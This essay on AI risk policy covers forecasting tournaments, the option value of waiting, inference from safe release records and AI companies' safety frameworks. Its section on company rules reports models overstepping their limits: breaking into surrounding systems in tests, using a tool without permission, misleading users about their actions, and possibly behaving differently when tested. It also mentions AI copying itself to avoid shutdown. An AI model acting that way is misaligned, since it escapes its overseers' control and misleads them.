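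In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on questions whose answers could be checked. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule based on real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group.

This is good evidence that the method can motivate people to look for the truth when they are able to find it. It is weaker evidence about AI risk, where forecasters may converge on an answer that is merely popular. Someone who believes the risk is 20% but expects the others to say 1% does best by reporting 1%, which gives her a reason to withhold anything she knows that they don't.

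Forecasters could also predict how their peers will judge an explanation, a question or a policy for reducing risk. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends this because ordinary tournaments depend on quick feedback, which isn't available for existential risk. The paper also argues that even modest improvements in forecasts one to five years ahead could save a great many lives in expectation. Improving these forecasts is more achievable than forecasting 2100 accurately, because many of them can eventually be scored.

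### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament applied these methods on a large scale. Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts alone and then in teams. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy, and used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030.

The next table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the AI figures come from a follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For AI, the tournament counted a fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction.

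| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Global catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Some participants later commented on the announcement and blamed the debate's format for changing so few minds. They described hastily written notes and replies that took more than a week. Another reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical of their fields.

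Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about how fragile civilisation is in general, rather than about AI.

People who were better at predicting other participants' views gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. Superforecasters did better at this mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had spent years discussing forecasts together, so their advantage could come from knowing their colleagues rather than from any special knowledge of extinction. The result would favour the low estimates if people who predict others' views well also tended to predict catastrophes well.

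The institute also surveyed the public and found that the wording of a question could change the answer. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and one in 15 million when they answered in odds, after seeing different examples. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on tournament participants because they had more practice with probabilities or had already formed opinions. Nobody had tested the participants for this effect, and even a much smaller one could move a forecast across the 0.4% threshold in the worked example.

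### The adversarial collaboration

Rosenberg and colleagues then tested whether more time and better discussion would reduce disagreement. In April and May 2023 they recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent a median of 31. Moderators ran about 35 video calls in which a sceptic and a concerned participant each had to summarise the other's view before looking for evidence that might change their minds.

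Both groups could explain the opposing arguments well, but they still disagreed. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had started to take the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The 0.1% and 25% that Lohn quotes are the medians from the start of the project, while the worked example uses the medians from the end. The higher median was 250 times the lower one before the discussions and about 170 times afterwards. In each pair, one median is above the 0.4% threshold and the other is below it, so the government faces the same choice with either pair.

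The gap is wide partly because of how participants were recruited. Rosenberg and colleagues chose sceptics who had put the risk of extinction below 1% and looked for concerned participants who would put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with names supplied by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The medians therefore describe two selected groups, not general opinion. At the end of the study, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

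The question also defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The researchers also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 32%.

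In the worked example, if the death of everyone is a loss of 1,000 units, the death of 60% is a loss of about 600. If Restrict also halves this risk, its action threshold is 2/(0.5 × 600), or about 0.67%. The median sceptic's own estimate is high enough to justify Restrict. One sceptic told the researchers, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The groups agreed even more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Both groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected that in 2450, which would give governments centuries to prepare.

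### Evidence that might change their minds

The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. They and the researchers produced about 250 ideas, and the participants then made forecasts on 37 questions, all but one about events before 2030.

The researchers measured how informative each question was. In one of their examples, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise to 28% if this happened and fall to about 15.7% if it didn't.

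Uncertainty about an event with probability p can be measured by

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is zero when p is 0% or 100%. Alice's uncertainty is 0.500 now, and she expects it to be 0.35 × 0.593 + 0.65 × 0.435, or 0.490, once she has the answer. The question would therefore remove about 2% of her uncertainty. A crystal ball that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it.

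Rosenberg and colleagues call this the value of information, but it doesn't measure how much an answer would help a decision-maker. Alice's estimate would be far above the 0.4% threshold whatever the answer, so a government that shared her views would restrict either way, at a cost of 2 units. The answer would change the government's decision only if the threshold lay between 15.7% and 28%.

The answer to the most informative question on the list would remove 5% of the median concerned participant's uncertainty and 10% of the median sceptic's. One of the best questions for bringing the two groups closer together was whether METR or a similar AI-testing organisation would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

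The change is this small partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever raise that estimate to 1%. Hickman's imaginary sceptic overlooked this limit. The next table shows what would happen if some of the unlikely events occurred. Each figure is a group median, so the figures in a row may not match any one person's beliefs.

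| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' probability of the event | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens | Concerned group's probability of the event | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Two AI disasters kill large and growing numbers of people | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| Technology that could cause extinction is expected | 20% | 0.75% | 40% | 25% |
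| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Researchers solve the problem of aligning AI | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

Any of the first four events would raise the median sceptic's forecast above the 0.4% threshold, but none on the list would lower the median concerned participant's forecast below it. If the cost were 25 units and the threshold 5%, a solution to alignment would change the concerned group's choice.

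These answers were not very stable. In a quick version of the question about AI disasters, which took about ten minutes, the concerned group's median estimate if the disasters happened was 37%. In a more careful version that took about an hour, it was 17%, lower than their estimate without the disasters, perhaps because they expected the disasters to lead to strict rules. A government that planned its response around either figure would be relying on a judgement that could change after another hour's thought.

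### The record on questions that have been settled

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

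The other three AI questions concerned standard tests of language models.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

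All four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one result than to four. If they were independent, the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the product of the ratios in the four rows. A single result would favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1, which is still a good reason to give their forecasts of AI progress more weight.

The olympiad result is a much weaker reason to accept their estimates of extinction. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected powerful AI this century. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.12% if AI solved new mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it didn't. They disagreed with the concerned group mainly about what powerful AI would do, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The olympiad result provides almost no evidence about these questions.

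The forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts were closer than the superforecasters on AI but further off on hydrogen, which suggests that they expected faster progress in general.

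Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. That rule gives little help with an AI catastrophe because such events have no past trend.

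The institute also checked whether the most accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, and found no significant correlation for any of the risks. The test could have missed a real connection, because it used only 38 questions, many of them about things that change slowly. For now, a government can't use the results to decide how much weight to give the sceptics.

More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Most questions from the adversarial collaboration will also have answers by then. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much a group's success on these questions should count in favour of its forecast for 2100.

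Some evidence suggests that people can forecast decades ahead. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research by Philip Tetlock and others in which experts' 25-year forecasts on some political questions were more accurate than predictions based on simple historical frequencies, though much less accurate than forecasts over two years or less. The questions concerned slow changes in world politics, so the result may not apply to a new technology.

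### AI forecasters

AI systems could soon make good forecasts much cheaper. Researchers compare them with people on ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced as a standard test of AI forecasting. When the Forecasting Research Institute updated the test, it contrasted the statistician Nate Silver's guess that AI would match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years with the economist Tyler Cowen's guess of one or two years (*How well can large language models predict the future*).

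By summer 2026, Cowen's guess looked much better. Astral Codex Ten reported that specialised AI forecasters matched or beat top humans on ordinary questions with clear answers, and that general-purpose models were about six months behind.

Others dispute this. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* described superforecasters as leading in every category around March 2026, but the company sells the superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professionals outscored AI systems in four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though their lead in one was small enough to be luck. It also argues that studies testing AI on past events may be unreliable, because information about the outcomes may have leaked into the system. Part of the disagreement probably comes from when the comparisons were made, since AI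 systems were improving quickly.

AI may have caught up on ordinary questions, but governments also need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a catastrophe with and without restrictions on AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute found in about 2025 that AI systems were significantly worse at these. Experts there expected gradual improvement, but in 2026 they still considered the systems worse than top superforecasters.

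A forecast conditional on a policy can also differ from a forecast of the policy's effect. The concerned group's median forecast of the risk was 18% if governments adopted a set of AI regulations and about 28% if they didn't, while the sceptics' was 0.10% and 0.14%. In both groups, the risk is about a third lower with regulation. If regulation caused a reduction of that size, the threshold for Restrict would be 0.6% instead of 0.4%. But governments may regulate because AI has already become alarming, which would make regulation look less effective than it is. They may also regulate because they are well run, which would make regulation look more effective than it is, since a well-run world would be safer anyway.

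Researchers at the institute are studying this difference with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can return to a saved game, change one decision and play on, which shows what the decision caused. An AI forecaster that can't predict these effects in a game would be a poor guide to the effects of a law.

Human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, that year. The post considers two explanations. The misses may be one large mistake about the speed of progress from 2022 to 2026, repeated across many related questions. Or the usual method, which starts from historical frequencies and makes small adjustments, may work poorly for AI. Telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress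 doesn't help, because the forecaster just raises all its estimates without working out what rapid progress would lead to.

No amount of computing power can provide the missing outcome either. Researchers could in principle train a model without any knowledge of recent decades and test its long-range forecasts against what happened, but this would reveal little about its ability to forecast extinction, because humanity survived those decades.

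### Smaller harms as a guide to larger ones

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook forecasts smaller, observable harms from AI as a guide to larger ones. These forecasts can be scored within a few years, as can the LEAP panel's forecasts of cybercrime losses, and the scores show who understands how AI causes harm.

It's harder to extrapolate from small harms to a global catastrophe. Suppose forecasters correctly predict ten AI accidents by 2100 that each kill at least 100 people. An event that killed 800 million would be eight million times that threshold. If the death tolls follow a Pareto distribution, the expected number of events at least that large depends on the distribution's exponent, a.

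| Exponent a | Expected number of global catastrophes by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | About one in 800,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.35% |
| 0.4 | 1.7% |

Ten accidents would leave an uncertainty of about a third in the estimate of a, so a government couldn't use them to determine whether the risk was above 0.4%. The calculation also depends on the assumption that large disasters are bigger versions of small ones. This is reasonable for asteroids, but an AI that tries to take control from people might succeed completely or not at all. A good record on small accidents would then be weak evidence about the disaster that worries the concerned group most.

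### The chance that the argument is wrong

Without a track record to go on, a government has to judge the reasoning behind an estimate. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) how to allow for mistakes in it. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument about its probability is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

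People often report only P(X given A), the probability of X if the argument is sound. This is a serious omission when that probability is far smaller than the chance that the argument is flawed.

Their main example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Before it started in 2008, some people feared that it would create tiny black holes that could swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing equally violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or much denser stars.

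Suppose, for illustration, that such an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, that one argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that the risk is one in 10,000 if this argument has one. The total risk is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the argument's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A flaw wouldn't mean that the collider was dangerous, since the argument's conclusion could still be true.

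The physicists who studied whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere faced the same difficulty. In a 1946 report, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller confirmed the earlier reassuring result but called for more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1954, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test was about two and a half times as powerful as American scientists expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react.

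The formula matters most for very low estimates of AI risk. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration ended with an estimate of 0.0001%, or one in a million. Suppose the risk would be 1% if the sceptic's reasoning were wrong. The sceptic would then have to be at least 99.99% sure of that reasoning to justify the estimate, and arguments about future technology rarely warrant so much confidence.

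The median sceptic's 0.12% is easier to defend. If it came from an argument with a 5% chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 10%, the overall risk would be about 0.6%, enough to justify Restrict. But a careful forecaster may have already allowed for her own mistakes, and adding them again would count them twice. A government should therefore ask whether her figure already includes them. For the concerned group, a 5% chance that their reasoning is wrong and the risk is zero would lower the estimate only from 20% to 19%.

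Independent arguments can make a low estimate more trustworthy. If the collider had a second safety argument, as reliable as the first and based on different physics, the chance of both being flawed would be one in a million, and the total risk would fall back to about one in a billion. The AI sceptics have several arguments, including the difficulty of killing everyone and the number of things that would have to go wrong by 2100. But they also tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and if AI speeds up change, several of their arguments could fail together.

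## What to do when the evidence would come too late

When a government can't tell whose reasoning to trust, waiting for better evidence makes sense only if that evidence is likely to arrive while the government can still act on it. With AI, the clearest evidence of danger might be a catastrophe that the government can no longer prevent.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied projects that nobody can undo. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the simplest version of the argument. A government can develop a piece of land now, which it cannot undo, or preserve it and choose again once it knows what each use is worth.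 The benefit of being able to choose again is called option value.

The same reasoning applies to a new AI system. Suppose the system has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and launching it would bring a benefit of 100 units if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous. Nobody can undo a launch. Launching has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45 units, and never launching is worth zero.

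The government could also wait a year, at a cost of 5 units. If the system is dangerous, the year will reveal this with probability d. The government then cancels the launch if it learns of a danger and goes ahead otherwise. Waiting is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × (1 − d) × 1,000 − 5 = 90 − 50(1 − d)

This is more than 45 when d is above 10%. If the year were certain to reveal any danger, waiting would be worth 90.

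Option value is the average result of choosing after learning the facts, minus the average result of making the best choice beforehand. When d is 100%, it is 95 − 45, or 50 units, which is ten times the loss from waiting. Like the value of a frost forecast, it can't be negative. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so someone who only wants to minimise expected loss should count it too.

Fisher stresses that postponing has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn something by waiting. Learning has value only if she can still change her plans.

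False alarms make waiting less attractive. If there is also a probability f that a safe system will look dangerous after the year of waiting, the government loses another 95 × f units on average by cancelling launches that would have gone well. When d is 50%, waiting is better than proceeding only if f is below about 21%.

Another possibility is to launch now and watch for trouble. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) examines this kind of choice for a polluted lake. If the authorities control the pollution, they can lift the controls if they later find that the lake was in no danger, but without controls the trout may disappear and never return, even after the water is clean. Nobody knows in advance when the damage will become permanent.

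Suppose an AI system's point of no return is equally likely to fall in any of the ten years after its launch, and any warning would come at the end of the fourth year. There is a 40% chance that the warning would come too late. Launching and watching is worth 45 + 30d, because the government can use only 60% of the warnings. If waiting would produce the same warnings before the launch, it is better when d is above 25%, rather than 10%. The threshold is higher because the government still gives up 5 units by waiting, but gains only the warnings that would otherwise have come too late.

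### When only the catastrophe would reveal the danger

If nothing short of the catastrophe would reveal the danger, d is zero. Waiting is then worth 40 units, 5 less than proceeding, and the government learns nothing from it, so it should choose between launching now and never launching. A larger loss can change which of those is better, but waiting for information still wouldn't be worthwhile.

The next table shows how high the chance of discovering a danger during the year must be for waiting to be the best of the three choices. The chance that the system is dangerous is 5% in every row.

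| Loss if the system is dangerous | Best choice without waiting | Waiting is better if d is above |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Launch now | 50% |
| 1,000 | Launch now | 10% |
| 1,900 | Launching and never launching are equal | 5.3% |
| 10,000 | Never launch | 82% |
| 1 million | Never launch | 99.8% |

Waiting is easiest to justify when the government would otherwise find it hard to choose. When the loss is a million units, a year without bad news isn't reassuring enough to justify going ahead unless the year would have revealed almost any danger. People who think the loss is enormous therefore can't defend a temporary pause just by pointing to the size of the loss. They need to explain what the pause would reveal, or argue for a permanent ban.

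A pause can also make the system safer, which is the main reason for delay in Bostrom's timing model. In the example with a loss of 1,000 units, pausing for a year of safety research would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from 5% to below about 4.5%, even if researchers learned nothing about whether this particular system was dangerous.

### What a safe record proves

No AI system released so far has caused human extinction. This is some evidence that the next one won't either, but its strength depends on which risks it is supposed to rule out.

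Suppose the government starts with even odds that releases carry no risk of catastrophe or that each one carries an independent risk of 5%. If the risk is 5%, the chance of 20 safe releases in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%. After 20 safe releases, Bayes' rule therefore gives a probability of 0.36/(0.36 + 1), or about 26%, that the releases are risky. The next table also shows the results for a risk of 0.5% per release.

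| Safe releases so far | Probability that each release has a 5% risk | Probability that each release has a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 26% | 47% |
| 60 | 4.4% | 43% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 38% |

After 20 safe releases, the first government should still put the risk of the next one at about 1.3%. That is more than three times 0.4%, the threshold for Restrict when restricting a single release costs 2 units and halves its risk. A hundred safe releases nearly rule out a 5% risk but are only weak evidence against a 0.5% risk. The government would need about 750 safe releases to be 95% confident, in the usual statistical sense, that the risk per release is below 0.4%.

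Even these figures hold only if all releases carry the same risk. A record of safe chatbot releases may be weak evidence about a system that can run a company or break into computer networks. If the government sees a 50% chance that the next system is too different for the record to apply, then after 20 safe releases it would put the probability that this system carries the 5% risk at about 38%, halfway between 26% and the original 50%.

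The record is also hard to interpret if the catastrophe would kill everyone, because anyone alive to examine it will find that all the releases were safe, whether the risk per release was zero or 5%. Someone could conclude that the record is no evidence at all and that the probability should stay at 50%.

That conclusion seems too strong. Imagine a patient who has had 20 operations from a surgeon who is either excellent or kills one patient in 20. She could not have observed her own death, but she has good reason to think better of the surgeon, because she was more likely to survive all 20 operations if he was excellent. The 26% figure comes from applying the same reasoning to humanity. The puzzle is harder if there are many civilisations, because some will survive by luck and they will all have perfect records.

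This puzzle does not arise for accidents that leave witnesses. If AI had nearly caused a catastrophe several times, people would be alive to count the near misses. A government would learn more from investigating them than from counting the years in which nobody died, though extrapolating from smaller harms to larger ones would still be a problem.

### Models of gradual adoption

Governments can allow a technology to be released in part, rather than everywhere or not at all. Hanemann (1989) warned in *Information and the concept of option value* that some results about option value need changing when a project can go ahead in part. Economists have since built models of AI that allow for partial release.

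*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy with many sectors, such as education and banking. Each can keep its old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous. If it does, some of the sectors using it can't switch back, and the harm they suffer grows with the technology's power. Society becomes more optimistic with each year that passes without a disaster, as in the example of the 20 releases.

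A sector should adopt the technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. In their illustration, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back afterwards. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The next table applies their formula to two growth rates for the new technology.

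| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance that a disaster is coming | Sectors that should have adopted, at 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have adopted, at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | All | 58% |

Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. A technology that improves faster should usually spread more slowly, because faster improvement increases the possible harm. It also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. If the harm in each sector is smaller than what the technology produces there, a technology that improves faster should instead spread more quickly.

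Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt too early if other people bear part of the harm. They suggest taxes on use, or a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

Their model suits a technology that might damage schools or banks, because a sector that hasn't adopted the technology avoids the damage. Waiting to adopt a system wouldn't protect a sector if that system tried to kill everyone. The model also assumes that society learns about the technology at the same speed however little it uses it.

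Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much depends on that last assumption. He compares learning in a laboratory with learning by doing, where people discover harms only by using the technology. In his two-period model, wider use in the first period makes any harm more likely to be discovered before the second.

His model gives the results below for a technology that brings 100 units per period if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it isn't, when both periods count equally. (The 2024 manuscript prints slightly different formulas, but they don't follow from its own payoffs.)

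| Chance that the technology is harmful | Best first-period use if nobody can learn | If use reveals harm and people can reverse it | If use reveals harm but people can't reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 10% | None | 100% | 45% |
| 20% | None | None | None |

If there is a 10% chance that the technology is unsafe, using it in the first period has an expected loss of 10 units. If people can stop using it later, the loss is worth accepting, because there is a 90% chance that they will discover it is safe and gain 100 units in the second period. In that case, they learn more by adopting it faster. If they can't stop, they should try it on less than half the possible scale. At 8%, they would adopt it fully if they didn't expect to learn more, so the prospect of learning makes them more careful instead of less.

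Gans writes mainly about lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. His argument is persuasive for harms like these, because it is hard to discover in a laboratory how, for example, a chatbot changes a school. It doesn't support releasing a system that might cause extinction, because nobody would survive to use what they learned. The argument could apply to a small, isolated trial of such a system, if the isolation could be trusted.

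*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company scales up a technology over time and can't scale it back. The company knows at least as much as the government about the danger, but it may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than the rest of society. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology can advance in each period, which the government revises as it learns.

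The policy is robust because the company may go slower than the limit. If a company that cares less about the harm than society does still chooses to hold back, it must have a good reason, and society benefits from its caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better guarantee against the worst case, whatever the company knows privately. They also show that, of the policies that match this guarantee, theirs is the only one a government would never have reason to abandon later. This matters because companies may doubt that a government will keep its word.

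The government still needs its own estimate of the probability of danger to set the limit. The sceptics and the concerned group would choose very different limits, so the policy solves the problem of the company's private knowledge but does not settle the disagreement between forecasters.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies that buy AI and finds no general rule that they should hurry or wait. A trial is worthwhile if the company can still use what it learned after the next model replaces the current one. The same test is useful for government trials, because a study of a model that will soon be obsolete may reveal little about its successor.

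### Rules that AI companies have used before they had proof

AI companies face this problem whenever they train a model, because they can't be sure what it will be able to do until they have built it. Some have written rules for what to do when a model's abilities are unclear.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. The company won't release a model that reaches the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development. In February 2026, it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution.

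On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the Critical level. A model is at that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and set up monitors to interrupt risky actions.

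OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and delayed a larger training run until 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with stronger protections.

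The phrase "cannot rule out" places the burden of proof on anyone who says a model is below the threshold. This makes sense when the precaution is minor compared with the harm, as it was for the fruit grower. The stricter controls were in place 25 days before OpenAI confirmed they were necessary, but one correct alarm doesn't show how often such alarms would be false.

OpenAI also decided for itself whether its safeguards were good enough for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

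A perfect test result has the same limits as a safe record. If a model misbehaves in 3% of cases, it still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent tests. It may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

The Hugging Face incident happened before OpenAI had classified any model as Critical, so the framework's threshold, which is based on what a model can do, gave no reliable warning of what a less capable model would do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

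On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model hadn't quite met the standard for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what work it had done (The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*). Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reported that the model had tried to use a tool without proper permission and was more likely to mislead users about its actions. It added that OpenAI might use the underlying model for further training.

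This kind of warning makes waiting worthwhile because it came from tests and led to a decision before release. But it protected only against harm from the public release. A model can also do harm while a company is training it or using it internally, so a rule about releases leaves that danger to other safeguards.

Anthropic's original policy required the company to pause development if it couldn't put the necessary protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. The company now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its systems, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its plans for improving safety. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections.

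The new policy also provides for outside experts to review the Risk Reports. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. These reviews can expose weak reasoning, but development no longer stops automatically when a protection is missing.

Anthropic defended the change mainly by arguing that a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Similarly, *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may change its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

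The argument has some force in the launch example. Suppose a rival will launch an equally dangerous system with probability k, whatever the first company discovers. Waiting is then worthwhile only if d × (1 − k) is above 10%. If d is 50%, k must be below 80%. If d is 15%, a one-in-three chance that the rival launches is enough to make waiting pointless.

But every company can make this argument about the others, and if they all accept it, none will wait. The argument therefore supports a rule that binds all of them. It also depends on rivals ignoring a warning, but a company that published convincing evidence of danger might persuade some of them to stop.

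| Rule | Who has to prove what | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard | The company must show that a model is below the threshold to avoid stricter controls | Controls tighten |
| OpenAI's test for releasing a High or Critical model | The company must satisfy itself that its safeguards are sufficient | The company decides |
| Anthropic's policy before 2026 | The company must have the required protections in place | Development pauses |
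| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | The company must publish its assessment, which outsiders can challenge | The company decides |

None of these rules requires a company to justify a launch to the people who would bear the risk. An outside evaluator with the power to delay a launch would bring the rules closer to requiring this.

The chance of discovering a danger in time, d, also depends on what counts as a warning. A capability test can come early, but it doesn't show how a model will behave. A behaviour test measures that more directly, though a deceptive model might pass it. An accident is hard to dispute, but by then somebody has been harmed, and the next one may be too large to learn from. Using all three raises d, as long as they don't all miss the same kinds of danger.

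### Waiting, restricting or proceeding

A government can reduce the risk before any warning arrives. Suppose it can apply Restrict, which gives up 2 units of value and halves the risk, to the AI system in the launch example. With an initial risk of 5%, restricting now is worth 70.5 units, compared with 45 for an unrestricted launch. Waiting and then launching without restrictions is better than restricting now only if d is above 61%.

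The government can also wait a year, cancel the launch if it discovers a danger, and otherwise launch with the restriction. The next table compares all the choices, including never launching, for three estimates of the risk.

| Chance that the system is dangerous | No warning is possible (d = 0) | Half of dangers would show up (d = 50%) | Most dangers would show up (d = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
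| 5% | Restrict now | Wait, then restrict | Wait, then restrict |
| 20% | Never launch | Wait, then restrict | Wait, then restrict |

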